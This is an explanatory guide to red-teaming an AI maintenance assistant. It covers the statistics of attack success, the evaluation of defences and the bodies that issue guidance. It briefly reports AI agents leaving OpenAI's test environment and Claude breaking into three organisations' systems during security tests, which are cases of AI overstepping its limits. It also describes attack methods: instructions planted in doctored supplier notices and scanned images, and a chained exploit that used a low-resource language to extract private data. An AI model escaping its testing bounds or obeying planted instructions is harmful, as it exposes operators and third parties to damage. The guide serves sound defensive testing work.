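The institute's annex, *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety Detailed Explanation Document* (2025), suggests one way to choose between scenarios. The team scores each scenario from 1 to 3 for feasibility and for impact, then adds the two scores. A total of 5 or 6 is high risk, 3 or 4 medium, and 2 low. An attack that needs no special knowledge gets 3 for feasibility, and one that needs advanced expertise or special privileges gets 1. In a worked example about an internal document chatbot, the institute listed seven scenarios and chose six for testing. It left out the one about mismatched document permissions, which it rated hard to carry out because the system did not manage such permissions.

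The distributor might score the false disconnection 3 for impact and 2 for feasibility, a total of 5. The leaked prices would also total 5, with 2 for impact and 3 for feasibility because any employee could attempt the leak. The dangerous advice would score 2 for each, a total of 4.

Adding the scores can hide a serious risk. Suppose a dishonest employee of the model's developer plants a backdoor that opens false orders. This would have the highest impact (3) and the lowest feasibility (1), for a total of 4. A supplier whose garbled scans slow the assistant down would have the lowest impact (1) and the highest feasibility (3), also for a total of 4. Few people would call these risks equal, but multiplying the scores also gives the same result for both, 3. The institute offers the method only as an example, and OWASP AI Exchange warns against dismissing severe outcomes because they rarely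 occur in tests. A simple remedy is to keep every scenario with an impact score of 3 on the list, whatever its total.

### Keeping the test from harming anyone

The testers need written authorisation from the owner of every system they attack. The distributor can't authorise an attack on its supplier's servers, and the terms of a commercial model may limit how many requests a customer can send. The Japanese institute advises testers not to flood shared services with requests, because this could affect other customers. It also asks the red team to tell the owners of connected systems what will happen and when.

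The replica prevents the worst accident, in which a test order sends a real crew to a real transformer. Live tests can also slow the service, and if a system learns from what users type, hostile inputs may damage it in ways that are hard to reverse. But a replica may not behave like the live system. OWASP AI Exchange tells testers to match the live system's model version, prompts, tools and permissions.

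Where a difference between the replica and the live system still matters, the distributor could authorise one harmless check on the live system as an exception to the scope. For example, a tester could upload a notice containing a nonsense phrase and no instructions, to see whether the library accepts it. The Japanese institute recommends deciding in advance how far to take each attack, from showing that it might work to carrying it out. The distributor would carry out attacks on the replica, but on the live system it would show only that they might work.

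The testers' accounts should work only on the replica and expire when the exercise ends. That way, someone who steals a tester's laptop, or an automated tool that runs out of control, can't use the accounts to reach the real maintenance system.

The person who can stop the exercise needs agreed criteria for doing so, such as any sign of test traffic on the live network. She also needs an up-to-date list of what the testers are doing because, as the institute points out, a real attack could arrive during the exercise. If the staff assumed that every strange event was part of the test, they could leave a real intruder unchallenged for hours. With the list, the duty control manager can check within minutes whether an event is part of the test.

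Automated testers need firmer limits because they can do a great deal before anyone notices a problem. In July 2026, AI agents left the environment where OpenAI was testing them. Australia's *Securing AI testing environments*, published in November 2026, recommends limited permissions, short-lived credentials and tested shutdown procedures for testing AI agents. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, advises using AI systems as red-teamers only where actions outside the agreed scope could not harm critical systems. The distributor can meet that condition by building the replica on a network with no route to its operational technology.

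### Running the attacks

OWASP AI Exchange recommends checking first that the safeguards work in ordinary use. If the maintenance system already lets any engineer open a disconnection order, a successful attack proves little about the assistant.

The Japanese institute then divides the attacks into three rounds. In the first, an automated tool sends a large collection of known attacks to find which types the model is vulnerable to. These tools are fast and repeatable, but they often report successes that aren't real, so a person has to check the promising results. In the second, the testers work backwards from a false disconnection order. They decide what the order would have to contain, what the model would have to write to create it, and then which planted passage might make the model write that. In the third, they send the attack through the whole system.

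In the distributor's third round, testers upload the doctored notice through the supplier portal, because pasting it into the chat window would skip the software that extracts text from documents and decides which ones to retrieve. OWASP AI Exchange suggests planting passages in documents that rank low in a search, since retrieval software sometimes picks unexpected ones. The testers also send false orders straight to the maintenance system, as suggested earlier, to see whether anything besides the assistant's written instructions prevents a disconnection.

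Microsoft's experience suggests trying simple attacks first. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that basic techniques often worked as well as mathematical ones, and sometimes better. In one operation, a model that accepts images usually refused to help with illegal activities when the testers asked in text, but often complied when they wrote the instructions on top of a picture. The distributor's suppliers send scanned delivery notes, so its testers should plant an instruction in a scan.

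In another Microsoft operation, testers combined several weaknesses, writing all their prompts by hand. They first prompted the system in a language that is scarce in training data, which led it to reveal some of its internal functions. They then used an indirect injection to generate a script that ran those functions, and used the script to extract private user data. A team that tested each weakness separately might have rated them all as minor.

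These are selected cases from one company's products, and Bullwinkel and colleagues don't report how often each technique succeeded. The cases are good evidence that such attacks can work, but they give little indication of how likely the attacks are to work on the distributor's assistant.

Human testers and automated tools find different weaknesses. Microsoft built PyRIT, an automated testing tool, because it had too many products to test entirely by hand. Srivastava and colleagues also favour automation with human oversight. The Japanese institute notes that AI agents can find attack routes that experts overlook, though someone has to spend time adjusting the agents' instructions.

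OWASP's *LLM Exploit Generation Guide 2.0* (2026) compares autonomous AI attackers with human-guided ones. Both reduced the expertise an attacker needed, but neither eliminated it. The autonomous agents often produced noisy, repetitive activity, while human-guided attacks could be quieter. Even if the distributor's security staff catch an AI agent within minutes, they may miss a careful person. At least one scenario should therefore include a human attacker trying to avoid notice.

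The Japanese institute suggests asking security staff to suppress some alerts during an exercise, because the attacks can generate a large volume of logs. It also recommends recording in the report whether the operator detected the successful attacks, which is hardly possible with the alerts off. The distributor could suppress them during the automated round and restore them for the final scenarios without telling the security staff when.

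The six engineers who approve orders on the replica are part of the system too. OWASP AI Exchange suggests testing whether urgency, confusion or fatigue leads people to approve things they would normally question. The testers could put one false order among 60 genuine ones near the end of a shift, then phone to say that a crew is waiting. Because the engineers have agreed to take part, they will probably be more alert than usual. If two of the six approve the false order, the failure rate in normal work may well be higher.

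After a successful attack, the testers should also look for lasting effects outside the assistant's memory. A deleted document can remain in a search index or a temporary store, so they can delete the doctored manual and ask the assistant about moisture limits again a week later.

The institute recommends recording every input, the test conditions and evidence of each success, because someone will need to reproduce the attack after the repair. A language model's answers to the same input vary, so the team must also decide beforehand how many times to repeat each attack and what counts as success. When the attacks end, the distributor closes the test accounts and restores any alerts or defences it changed.

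### Report, repair and retest

The testers report urgent flaws immediately instead of waiting for the final report. A finding in the report might read: "Using a supplier account, we uploaded a scanned safety notice. The assistant opened a disconnection order in 9 of 40 attempts. Two of six engineers approved the order when we phoned them, and security staff received no alert." The finding should also give the date, the assistant's version, the testers' level of access, and the exact text of the notice, which others need to repeat the attack. Because such a report would be very useful to an attacker, the institute calls for strict control over who can read it.

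OWASP AI Exchange treats gaps in coverage as findings. If the testers ran out of time before trying the leaked-prices scenario over long conversations, they have to report that. The Japanese institute also asks for a record of any serious scenario that the team decided not to run for ethical or legal reasons.

Under the institute's method, the red team writes a report on its attacks, and the manager responsible for the system then writes a final report that adds the effect on the business and possible improvements. The manager understands the business better than the testers do but has a reason to play down flaws in her own system, so senior managers should also receive the red team's report, unedited.

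The distributor can make repairs in stages. On the day of the finding, it can withdraw the assistant's permission to open disconnection orders. Within a month, it can change the approval screen to show the document that prompted each order. A lasting repair, such as the inspection-record check suggested earlier, may take longer. The institute recommends combining measures that prevent an attack with others that detect and respond to it. According to NeuralTrust, the draft of OWASP's manual goes further, pairing every confirmed attack with a way to detect it and reusing the attack as a regression test.

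Under the Japanese guide, the red team disbands once management approves the improvement plan, before anyone has made the repairs. The guide recommends another round of red teaming only "if necessary". This leaves a gap, because by then the people who know the attack best may be working for another client. OWASP AI Exchange makes a retest the last of its eight steps, and the distributor's scope requires the testers to do one.

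The retest should include new versions of the attack as well as the original. If the supplier has only added a filter that blocks the wording of the doctored notice, the original attack will fail and the repair will appear to work. The testers can reword the passage, move it to another page or put it in a different supplier's manual. If any version leads the assistant to open a disconnection order again, the finding stays open.

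## What test results prove

Suppose the supplier adjusts the assistant, and the testers then upload 300 doctored notices to the replica without getting a single false order. The distributor's managers want to know whether they can restore the assistant's permission for the winter. How strongly the 0% result supports doing so depends on how the testers arrived at it.

### A percentage of what?

The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that achieve a goal defined in advance. In the finding described earlier, one safety notice produced a false order in 9 of 40 attempts, a rate of 22.5%.

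Testers can get very different success rates from the same attacks. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, participants could try an attack and see the agent's response before deciding whether to submit the attack for judging. Successful attacks made up 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of submissions.

Many researchers calculate success rates per harmful request instead of per attempt, counting a request as a success if any attack on it works. The result then depends heavily on which requests they choose. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined 160 supposedly harmful requests from a large study of jailbreaks. One asked how adult content creators manage their online presence, which a model can answer without breaking any sensible rule. Of the ten requests about political activities, they judged one a clear violation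 of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two harmless. The original study had reported success rates above 80% in that category as evidence of a weakness.

Someone also has to decide whether each attempt succeeded. A script can count false work orders, but a person or another language model has to grade the assistant's advice, and graders make mistakes. If the true success rate is *a*, the expected reported rate is:

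**(share of real successes the grader recognises × a) + (share of failures it counts as successes × (1 − a))**

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks on two systems succeed equally often and the grader is right 80% of the time on both. The reported rates still differ by 14 percentage points, because the grader makes different kinds of mistakes on each system:

| | System A | System B |
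|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 50% | 50% |
| Real successes the grader recognises | 76% | 90% |
| Failures it counts as successes | 16% | 30% |
| Reported success rate | 46% | 60% |

The distributor choosing between two assistants could easily misread a comparison like this. It should ask for the grader's error rates on each product, because overall accuracy doesn't show how those rates differ.

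### One attempt or many

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the odds of another. All k attempts then fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so the chance of at least one success is:

**1 − (1 − p)ᵏ**

For an attack with a 1% chance per attempt, this gives:

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
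| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 300 | 95% |

Chouldechova and colleagues found published comparisons that ignored the effect of repeated attempts on success rates. One study reported an 89% success rate for its own jailbreak method and 31% for a rival, but it had generated 392 responses to each request with its own method and only one with the rival. A method with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent attempts.

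Researchers sent plain requests, with no jailbreak, to a Llama 2 model 50 times each, on a setting that made its answers highly random. At least one attempt succeeded for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had scored 88% on that model. The two studies used different graders, so the comparison is rough, but much of a jailbreak's apparent effectiveness may come from repetition.

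A tester can also make the rate look lower by counting a goal as reached only when every attempt succeeds. *The Great Pretender* (2026) discusses this measure of reliability. An attack that works half the time has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts, but only a 3% chance of succeeding in all five. Either figure can appear in a report as the "attack success rate".

Another mistake is to put an average rate into the formula. Imagine two assistants that each face 100 attack goals, with an average attack success rate of 1%. Against the first assistant, each attempt at any goal has a 1% chance of success. Against the second, one goal succeeds every time and the other 99 never do. After 100 attempts at each goal, attackers will have achieved about 63 goals against the first assistant and only one against the second.

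Real systems fall between these extremes. VentureBeat reports Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.6 when it operated a computer through a graphical interface. Without added safeguards, a single injection attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. At that rate, the formula makes success almost certain within 200 attempts, but the measured rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. The measured rate was probably lower than the formula's because some scenarios were much harder to attack than others.

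In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) assume that the chance of success varies between goals according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. When the number of attempts per goal rises from n to a much larger N, the share of goals that no attempt has achieved is multiplied by about (n/N)ᵅ. The exponent α is small when many goals have a near-zero chance of success.

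If α is 0.4 and 100 attempts have failed to achieve 40% of an attacker's goals, 1,000 attempts should fail to achieve about 16%. Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts per goal to predict results at 1,000, with an average error of less than 2 percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler method. They also found that the ranking of attack methods can reverse as the number of attempts grows. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one method did worse than another on the first attempt but was doing better by the fifteenth.

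### When every attack fails

After all 300 notices fail, the testers can calculate the highest success rate that would still leave a 5% chance of seeing no successes. The 5% cutoff is conventional. Solving (1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300), which is just under 1%. The testers can therefore rule out rates above about 1% with 95% confidence, but the true rate could still be close to 1%. At that rate, an attacker who sent 100 notices would have about a 63% chance of causing at least one false order.

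A shortcut for this calculation is to divide 3 by the number of attempts. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication. The distributor's testers would need about 3,000 attempts without a success to bring the limit down to 0.1%.

The rule applies only if the events are independent and have a constant probability, according to a textbook summary, O'Reilly's *Case Summary*. The cases must also be a fair sample of those the conclusion is about. A surgeon can often assume that next month's patients will resemble last month's, and patients don't use what happened in earlier operations to make later ones fail.

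The testers' 300 attempts could well be 30 wordings tried ten times each. Repeating a wording shows how much the assistant's response to it varies, but it doesn't test any new wordings. If each wording counts as one case, the limit is about 10%. Even that figure holds only if the wordings are a random sample, and nobody can draw a random sample from all the notices an attacker might write.

A clean result also applies only to the set-up tested. VentureBeat reports that all 200 injection attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 failed in a restricted coding environment, so the shortcut gives an upper limit of 1.5% on the attack success rate there. Single attempts through a graphical interface succeeded against the same model 17.8% of the time.

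### An attacker who adapts

An attacker will drop the wordings that fail and improve the ones that nearly work, so the chance of success changes from one attempt to the next. It can fall as well as rise, because an engineer who has just caught a false order will probably look harder at the next one. Still, the average success rate of the testers' notices is a poor guide to how well a patient attacker's best notice would work.

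In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, successes kept rising roughly in line with attempts, and participants showed no sign of running out of ideas. A few skilled people contributed a disproportionate share of the successes, so the models would have looked safer if those people had not taken part.

The clearest evidence comes from *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), which tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the developers had reported attack success rates near zero, usually against fixed collections of attacks or weak automated ones. When attacks were adapted to each defence, most success rates exceeded 90%. The rate rose from 2% to 96% for one defence, and from as low as 1% to above 95% for two others. One of the more resistant defences held it to 71%. Human attackers in a competition with more than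 500 participants succeeded in every scenario they tried, while the fixed attacks succeeded in none.

Nasr and colleagues gave the attackers plenty of computing power and chose the attack they thought most likely to work on each defence. Their results show that the defences can fail, but not how often an ordinary criminal would break them. They acknowledge that filters still stop some unsophisticated attacks. They advise testers to try as hard as possible to break a defence, and say that even a failed attempt doesn't prove the defence is robust.

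The distributor should therefore give more weight to the effort behind a test than to the number of attempts. Two skilled testers who spend a week reworking 60 failed notices may provide better evidence than a tool that sends 300 old ones in an afternoon.

### How settings and graders changed official scores

Government institutes have studied how much the test itself affects the score. Their group, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, published its third joint exercise in July 2025. Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, France, Kenya, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the European Commission took part. The exercise aimed to improve testing methods rather than rank models, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025).

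*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the exercise in full. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which tested two models on 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were requests for help with a crime, some contained a malicious instruction hidden in material the agent had to read, and some were innocent requests that were easy to mishandle, such as posting a file of tweets when one contained a password.

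The larger model passed 33% to 57% of the tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller one passed 14% to 35%. These scores measure more than safety, because an agent could also fail by refusing innocent work or being unable to use its tools. Incompetence sometimes raised scores, too. On leaks of sensitive information, the smaller model scored about 8 percentage points better in Farsi than in English. The Canadian team suspected that the model was worse at following malicious instructions in Farsi, and expected models to become less safe as their Farsi improved. An operator that upgrades to a more capable model could lose this accidental protection.

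UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that two language models disagreed with human graders about 23% and 28% of the time on average when grading the same results. In individual languages, disagreement reached 36% for one model and 41% for the other. The models were usually too lenient. When an agent began a malicious task and then stopped to ask a question, people marked it as a failure, but some of the model graders passed it. In Mandarin, though, both models were stricter than the human graders.

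The UK led the other part, which tested how well two different models could solve hacking puzzles. Here a high score meant a more capable attacker. The teams changed the conditions to see what happened:

| Change | Effect on the scores |
|---|---|
| Different puzzles | One model solved about 68% of the puzzles in one collection and about 10% in a harder one |
| More randomness in the model's output (a higher "temperature") | The average score of one of the two models fell by about 39% across the range tested; the other changed little |
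| More attempts per puzzle | Uncertainty shrank over the first five attempts, then levelled off |
| Twice as much text allowed per attempt | Almost no additional successes |
| Removing one tool | A slight drop, as the models usually found a way round |

Each model solved roughly half the puzzles in the easier collection inconsistently, succeeding on some attempts and failing on others, so a single attempt could easily have been misleading. Seah and colleagues conclude that evaluators should always report the number of samples and a confidence interval, the range of true rates that fits the results.

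Faults in the test environment also distorted the scores. One puzzle's instructions misnamed a file, and this mistake alone caused four of ten attempts to fail. A search of the logs found signs of environment faults in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. The same kind of fault could make the distributor's assistant look secure. If the replica's document library silently rejects the doctored notices, the assistant never reads them and passes every time. The testers should check that each notice reached the model before they count an attack as failed.

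### What NIST's proof establishes

Even if no amount of testing can show that a defence will hold, a mathematical proof might show that it won't. On 9 June 2026, NIST announced a proof by Apostol Vassilev, lead author of its catalogue of attacks. Vassilev said it showed that there is "no finite set of guardrails that is universally robust against adversarial prompts". Guardrails are the rules and filters meant to stop a system from acting on unacceptable requests.

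In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2025) adapts the logician Kurt Gödel's 1931 result that a finite set of mathematical rules leaves some true statements unproved. He represents the guardrails as a program that accepts a statement only if it is true and comes with a proof the program can verify. He first assumes that prompts can be any length and that computing power is unlimited. The policy then blocks infinitely many prompts, since anyone can keep adding harmless text to a forbidden prompt.

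The argument has five steps:

1. Pick a large number n, and consider the statement "every program that outputs this prompt is longer than n bits".
2. Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. The statement is therefore true of infinitely many blocked prompts.
3. Write a program that searches through the blocked prompts and all possible proofs. It outputs the first prompt for which the checker accepts a proof of the statement.
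4. This program can be short, because only the number n in it has to change as n grows. Writing down one million, for example, takes just 20 bits. For a large enough n, the whole program is shorter than n bits.
5. If the search ever succeeded, a program shorter than n bits would have output a prompt that no such program can output. So it never succeeds, and the checker can't verify the statement for any prompt.

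The proof shows that the checker cannot verify some true statements about blocked prompts. But those statements are about the length of computer programs, not whether a prompt is harmful. A filter can block a prompt without finding the shortest program that would print it, and the policy blocks every prompt in the argument by definition.

Vassilev concludes that for any policy, some prompts will evade it. That may well be true of useful chatbots, but the proof doesn't establish it. A filter that rejects everything is a finite guardrail that no prompt can evade. Such a filter would be useless, so a theorem about evasion would also have to account for usefulness. The proof also doesn't rule out firm limits on what a system can do. If the assistant has no means of opening disconnection orders, no prompt will make it open one.

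A second version of the theorem covers real systems, which limit prompt length. It assumes that the system has every algorithm that outputs text up to that length. Because the number of prompts is finite, short programs might produce all the blocked ones. Vassilev counts this case as satisfying the theorem, but the statement about program length is then false, and it is not a weakness if a checker does not accept a false statement. His practical observation that nobody has the resources to try the huge number of possible prompts is more useful to testers.

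Neither version shows what share of attacks would succeed or how hard it would be to find one that does. Vassilev also points out that the proof doesn't show attackers how to construct an attack.

### Whether security has to be continuous

NIST concludes from the proof that organisations should treat security as work they can never finish. It recommends that red teams keep looking for new attacks, developers keep updating guardrails to block them, and organisations prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make new attacks cost more than attackers can afford.

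This doesn't follow from the theorem, which would apply equally to the updated guardrails. Vassilev's argument is economic, that each update blocks some known attacks and forces the attacker to spend resources on new ones. His paper says only that such updating "may be effective".

Developers can apparently make universal jailbreaks much more expensive, since FAR.AI's cost estimates, mentioned earlier, differed widely between models. But Nasr and colleagues also broke defences that had been trained on known attacks. A filter updated with last month's doctored notice will mainly stop people who copy it. Such a filter is still useful because, as Vassilev notes, attackers who find a weakness in one company's system soon try it on others.

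Regular retesting is justified even without the proof, because models and attacks keep changing. Dziemian and colleagues describe a competition that its organisers decided to repeat because fixed test sets go out of date quickly. The *Beam Model Technical Report* lists six rounds between late 2025 and August 2026.

NIST's advice about limiting damage has the strongest support, because restricting the assistant's permissions works even when nobody recognises the attack. It is also the cheapest part of the advice for the distributor to follow, since the company could hardly afford a permanent red team.

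### What a usable report contains

A reader who wasn't present at the test needs enough detail to judge how far the result applies. The distributor's report might include these entries:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Version tested | The model's version and settings, the assistant's standing instructions, tools, permissions and filters, and the dates of the test |
| Access | One supplier account and one engineer account; system diagrams from the third day; testers could see the assistant's responses and knew which filters were in use |
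| Goal and grading | A false disconnection order, counted by a script; a transformer engineer graded the advice and a colleague regraded a sample |
| Attempts | 9 successes in 40 attempts with one notice; the number of other wordings tried, the hours spent, and any attempts spoiled by faults in the replica |
| Severity | Could take a healthy transformer out of service on a very cold night |
| Repair | The supplier adjusted the assistant, and the maintenance system now rejects disconnection orders without an inspection record |
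| Retest | With the inspection check switched off, no false orders in 300 attempts (30 wordings, ten times each); with it on, the maintenance system rejected every false order the testers entered by hand |
| Next test | The changes that make the result out of date, and a latest date |

The retest tests each repair separately. If it tested them together, the inspection check could hide that the assistant still follows planted instructions, and nobody would find out until the check failed.

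The report should give a confidence interval with each rate. For 9 successes in 40 attempts, the interval is about 12% to 38%, and it applies only to the notice and settings tested. The earlier finding that two of six engineers approved the false order is much weaker evidence, with an interval of about 4% to 78%. The managers can conclude from it that approval sometimes fails, but they shouldn't base a forecast on "one in three".

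Severity needs its own entry because a low success rate can make a serious flaw look minor. The testers' record of every attempt also matters, because Chouldechova and colleagues found that errors in a published rate are often impossible to correct without detailed logs.

Some developers already publish part of this. A June 2026 report from Anthropic, for instance, has separate sections on outside red teaming, adaptive attackers and a live bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws.

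The last entry in the table is when the managers should stop relying on the result. The distributor should retest after any change to the model, its settings or its standing instructions, and whenever the assistant gains a tool, a permission or a new source of documents. It should also retest after changes to the approval screen or the inspection check, or after news of an attack that works on similar assistants. If none of these happens, the distributor could still repeat the test each autumn, before the cold weather makes a false disconnection most dangerous.

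## Who writes the guidance: governments, standards bodies and industry

The distributor has taken its list of attacks from NIST, its exercise plan from a Japanese government institute and many of its attack methods from OWASP. All three publish guidance, which is advice that a company may ignore. A standard is an agreed specification that an auditor can check a company against, and a regulation imposes a legal duty. An instruction such as "test the system for indirect prompt injection" could appear in guidance, a standard or a regulation. How much the distributor should rely on it depends partly on who wrote it, whom they consulted and what they stand to gain.

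### US agencies

NIST, which can't fine anyone, usually publishes a draft, invites comments and revises the text. Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security* (2026) describes one such draft, on protecting the data centres that train and run AI, which was open for comments until 25 September 2026. The article advises companies to comment so that the final version leaves them enough flexibility. Comments give NIST practical knowledge, but companies can also use them to soften what NIST will expect of them.

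NIST began its work on AI agents by seeking public input. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) reports that the agency asked about threats to agents, possible safeguards and ways to assess them, with responses due by 9 March. The initiative also aims to promote industry-led standards, so NIST doesn't intend to write all the guidance itself.

NIST's AI centre, CAISI, also tests models. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with reduced safeguards or none, so that testers could see what the models could do. The centre's newest agreements were with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

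CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA) write more for people who defend networks, often jointly and with allied agencies. Their consultation can be narrower. ExecutiveGov reports that one task group in NIST's consortium of outside organisations commented on the federal guidance on AI incidents. NIST had consulted more widely beforehand, with more than 400 people from government, industry, universities and civil society joining a workshop on the subject, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

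### Britain, Australia and Japan

In Britain, the NCSC, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, advises defenders, while the AI Security Institute tests models and does research. In January 2025, after a public consultation, the government published a voluntary code of practice for AI security, which it had intended from the start to turn into an international standard.

The Australian Signals Directorate, another intelligence agency, is Australia's lead author and published the guidance on AI agents with five partner agencies. An operator with sites in several of those countries can follow one document, but much of the text is general, probably partly because six agencies had to agree on it. Japan's AI Safety Institute publishes more detailed methods. It tried out the red-teaming guide on a real system, which is a good reason to trust the guide on practical matters such as contracts and clean-up.

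### ISO and ETSI

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) writes its AI standards with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). National standards bodies nominate the experts who draft the text, and the bodies vote on successive versions. Many of the experts work for companies with an interest in the standard. The process often takes about three years.

In 2023 ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, which sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI. An auditor can certify a company against it. A certificate shows the distributor that its supplier has a process for handling AI risks, but not whether anyone has tested the assistant with a doctored manual. ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, a 2025 technical specification, does give an overview of how to test AI systems. ISO/IEC 27090, on security threats to AI systems, and a part of the 42119 series on red teaming were still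 in preparation at the end of 2025. The distributor should check their current stage in ISO's catalogue before it cites either in a contract.

ETSI, a European standards organisation whose members include companies, governments and universities, moved faster because it had the British code to work from. It published a technical specification, TS 104 223, in April 2025 and a full European standard, EN 304 223, in January 2026. The standard's 13 principles cover an AI system from design to retirement and include security testing. It covers which precautions to take in more detail than how to attack a system.

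### OWASP, MITRE and the Cloud Security Alliance

OWASP relies on volunteers, many of whom work for security companies. They draft publicly and can publish quickly. OWASP's red-teaming manual went from a July draft to version 1.0 the same year.

MITRE maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of the methods attackers use against AI systems, with case studies. It follows the format of ATT&CK, MITRE's list of methods for conventional intrusions, which many security teams already use to label what they see on their networks. The distributor's security staff could therefore record a doctored manual and a stolen password in one system. MITRE is a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, so ATLAS is not purely an industry product.

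Volunteers at the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit whose members include cloud and security companies, published a guide to red-teaming AI agents in 2025. Neither this guide nor OWASP's manual is a standard in the sense used here, and a supplier that claims to be "OWASP compliant" may not have shown anyone its test results.

### What governments know and what companies can do

Intelligence and police agencies learn about attacks that victims never publicise. CISA could warn about AI-assisted intrusions in part because it had responded to many of them. Governments also have no testing service to sell, and they can bring competitors together. A statement by the Software & Information Industry Association in *Future of AI Innovation* (2026), from Sen. Young's office, refers to the US government's "singular convening power". The association represents software companies, yet it wants a federal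 agency to develop guidance and benchmarks for them.

The US government has other interests besides providing security guidance. The NSA gathers foreign intelligence as well as protecting American networks, so it may sometimes want to keep a weakness secret. Political priorities also change, and the 2023 executive order that defined AI red teaming lasted less than 15 months. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an apparent shift in federal policy from AI safety to AI security. A company that had built its tests around harmful or discriminatory outputs would have found that the government was now focused on other risks.

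NIST's AI centre has had three names. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that Congress has never formally authorised it. The Commerce Secretary renamed it in 2025 without a new law, and a successor could presumably change its purpose just as easily.

Agencies can also be slow. OWASP published its list of risks for AI agents in December 2025, and NIST released a draft index of attacks on agents eleven months later. The comparison is a little unfair, because NIST's centre had already published its hijacking experiment by then, and measuring how often attacks work takes longer than listing them.

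Companies have access to AI systems that governments must ask for. Microsoft's red team could attack more than 100 of the company's own products and see how their weaknesses related to each other. Testing firms also see many customers' systems, and they can try a new attack within days of reading about it. Guidance from people who test systems every week is likely to be better on practical detail, such as whether to upload a document through the portal or paste it into the chat.

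But some of these authors work for companies, such as Irregular, that sell the tests they recommend. Their advice may still be right, but they may leave out fixes that earn a testing firm nothing, such as withdrawing the assistant's permission to open disconnection orders. OWASP's criteria for choosing a red-teaming firm are some evidence against a general bias, because they warn buyers about practices that make sellers money.

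Skilled testers can also make mistakes. Anthropic disclosed in the summer of 2026 that its Claude model had broken into the systems of three organisations during security tests. According to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026), a faulty configuration at Irregular, Anthropic's testing partner, had given the model real internet access when it was supposed to be in a simulation.

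The distributor can reasonably use government documents to decide which threats and controls matter, and industry documents to plan the attacks. If a document recommends buying something, the distributor should check what its authors sell.

### Two bills that would give NIST more to do

The *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act*, S. 3952, would give NIST's centre the legal basis it lacks. Two Republican and two Democratic senators introduced it on 26 February 2026. The text, in U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), tells NIST to set up the centre within 90 days of the bill becoming law. It lists 17 functions, and several bear directly on security testing:

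- support AI red teaming and build test environments with allied countries
- publish tools and voluntary guidelines for finding weaknesses, including poisoned data
- check whether existing metrics and evaluations work
- write a toolkit for handling security incidents that involve AI

NIST would also consult a consortium of companies, researchers and civil society groups at least quarterly, and contribute to voluntary standards for testing parts of AI systems, including testing with people in the loop. Standards for that kind of testing would help the distributor, which relies on engineers to reject false work orders and has little guidance on how to test whether they do.

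The bill defines red teaming as "structured adversarial testing efforts" on an AI system. Unlike CISA's definition, this clearly includes a developer's attacks on its own model, but it still doesn't mention permission. The bill uses "blue-teaming" for reviewing the security of someone else's system and suggesting repairs, whereas a blue team normally defends its own side. If the bill passes, these terms will have another official meaning.

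Sen. Maria Cantwell, one of the sponsors, says the bill would bring private and government experts together to develop standards and tests, according to MeriTalk. The bill gives NIST no new enforcement powers. Companies could decide which of their contributions are confidential, and the centre would have to keep those from the public. That might persuade developers to share embarrassing test results, but outsiders couldn't check the conclusions NIST drew from them. The section that creates the centre sets no budget, though the centre's functions range from red teaming to watermarks and a list of occupations that need training.

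The draft *Great American AI Act*, from the House of Representatives, would authorise $100 million a year for the centre from 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that the draft combines provisions from several bipartisan bills and would also override some state laws on AI developers for three years. The centre's future would then depend partly on an argument about states' powers that has little to do with testing.

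The second bill, the *AI Cyber Defense Act*, is narrower. Reps. Pat Harrigan, a Republican, and George Whitesides, a Democrat, introduced it on 22 October 2026. According to MeriTalk, NIST would have 180 days to start working with AI companies on protecting their models and to set up a roundtable that includes operators of critical infrastructure. The roundtable would write voluntary standards for using AI in cyber defence, which NIST would publish within a year of the roundtable's creation.

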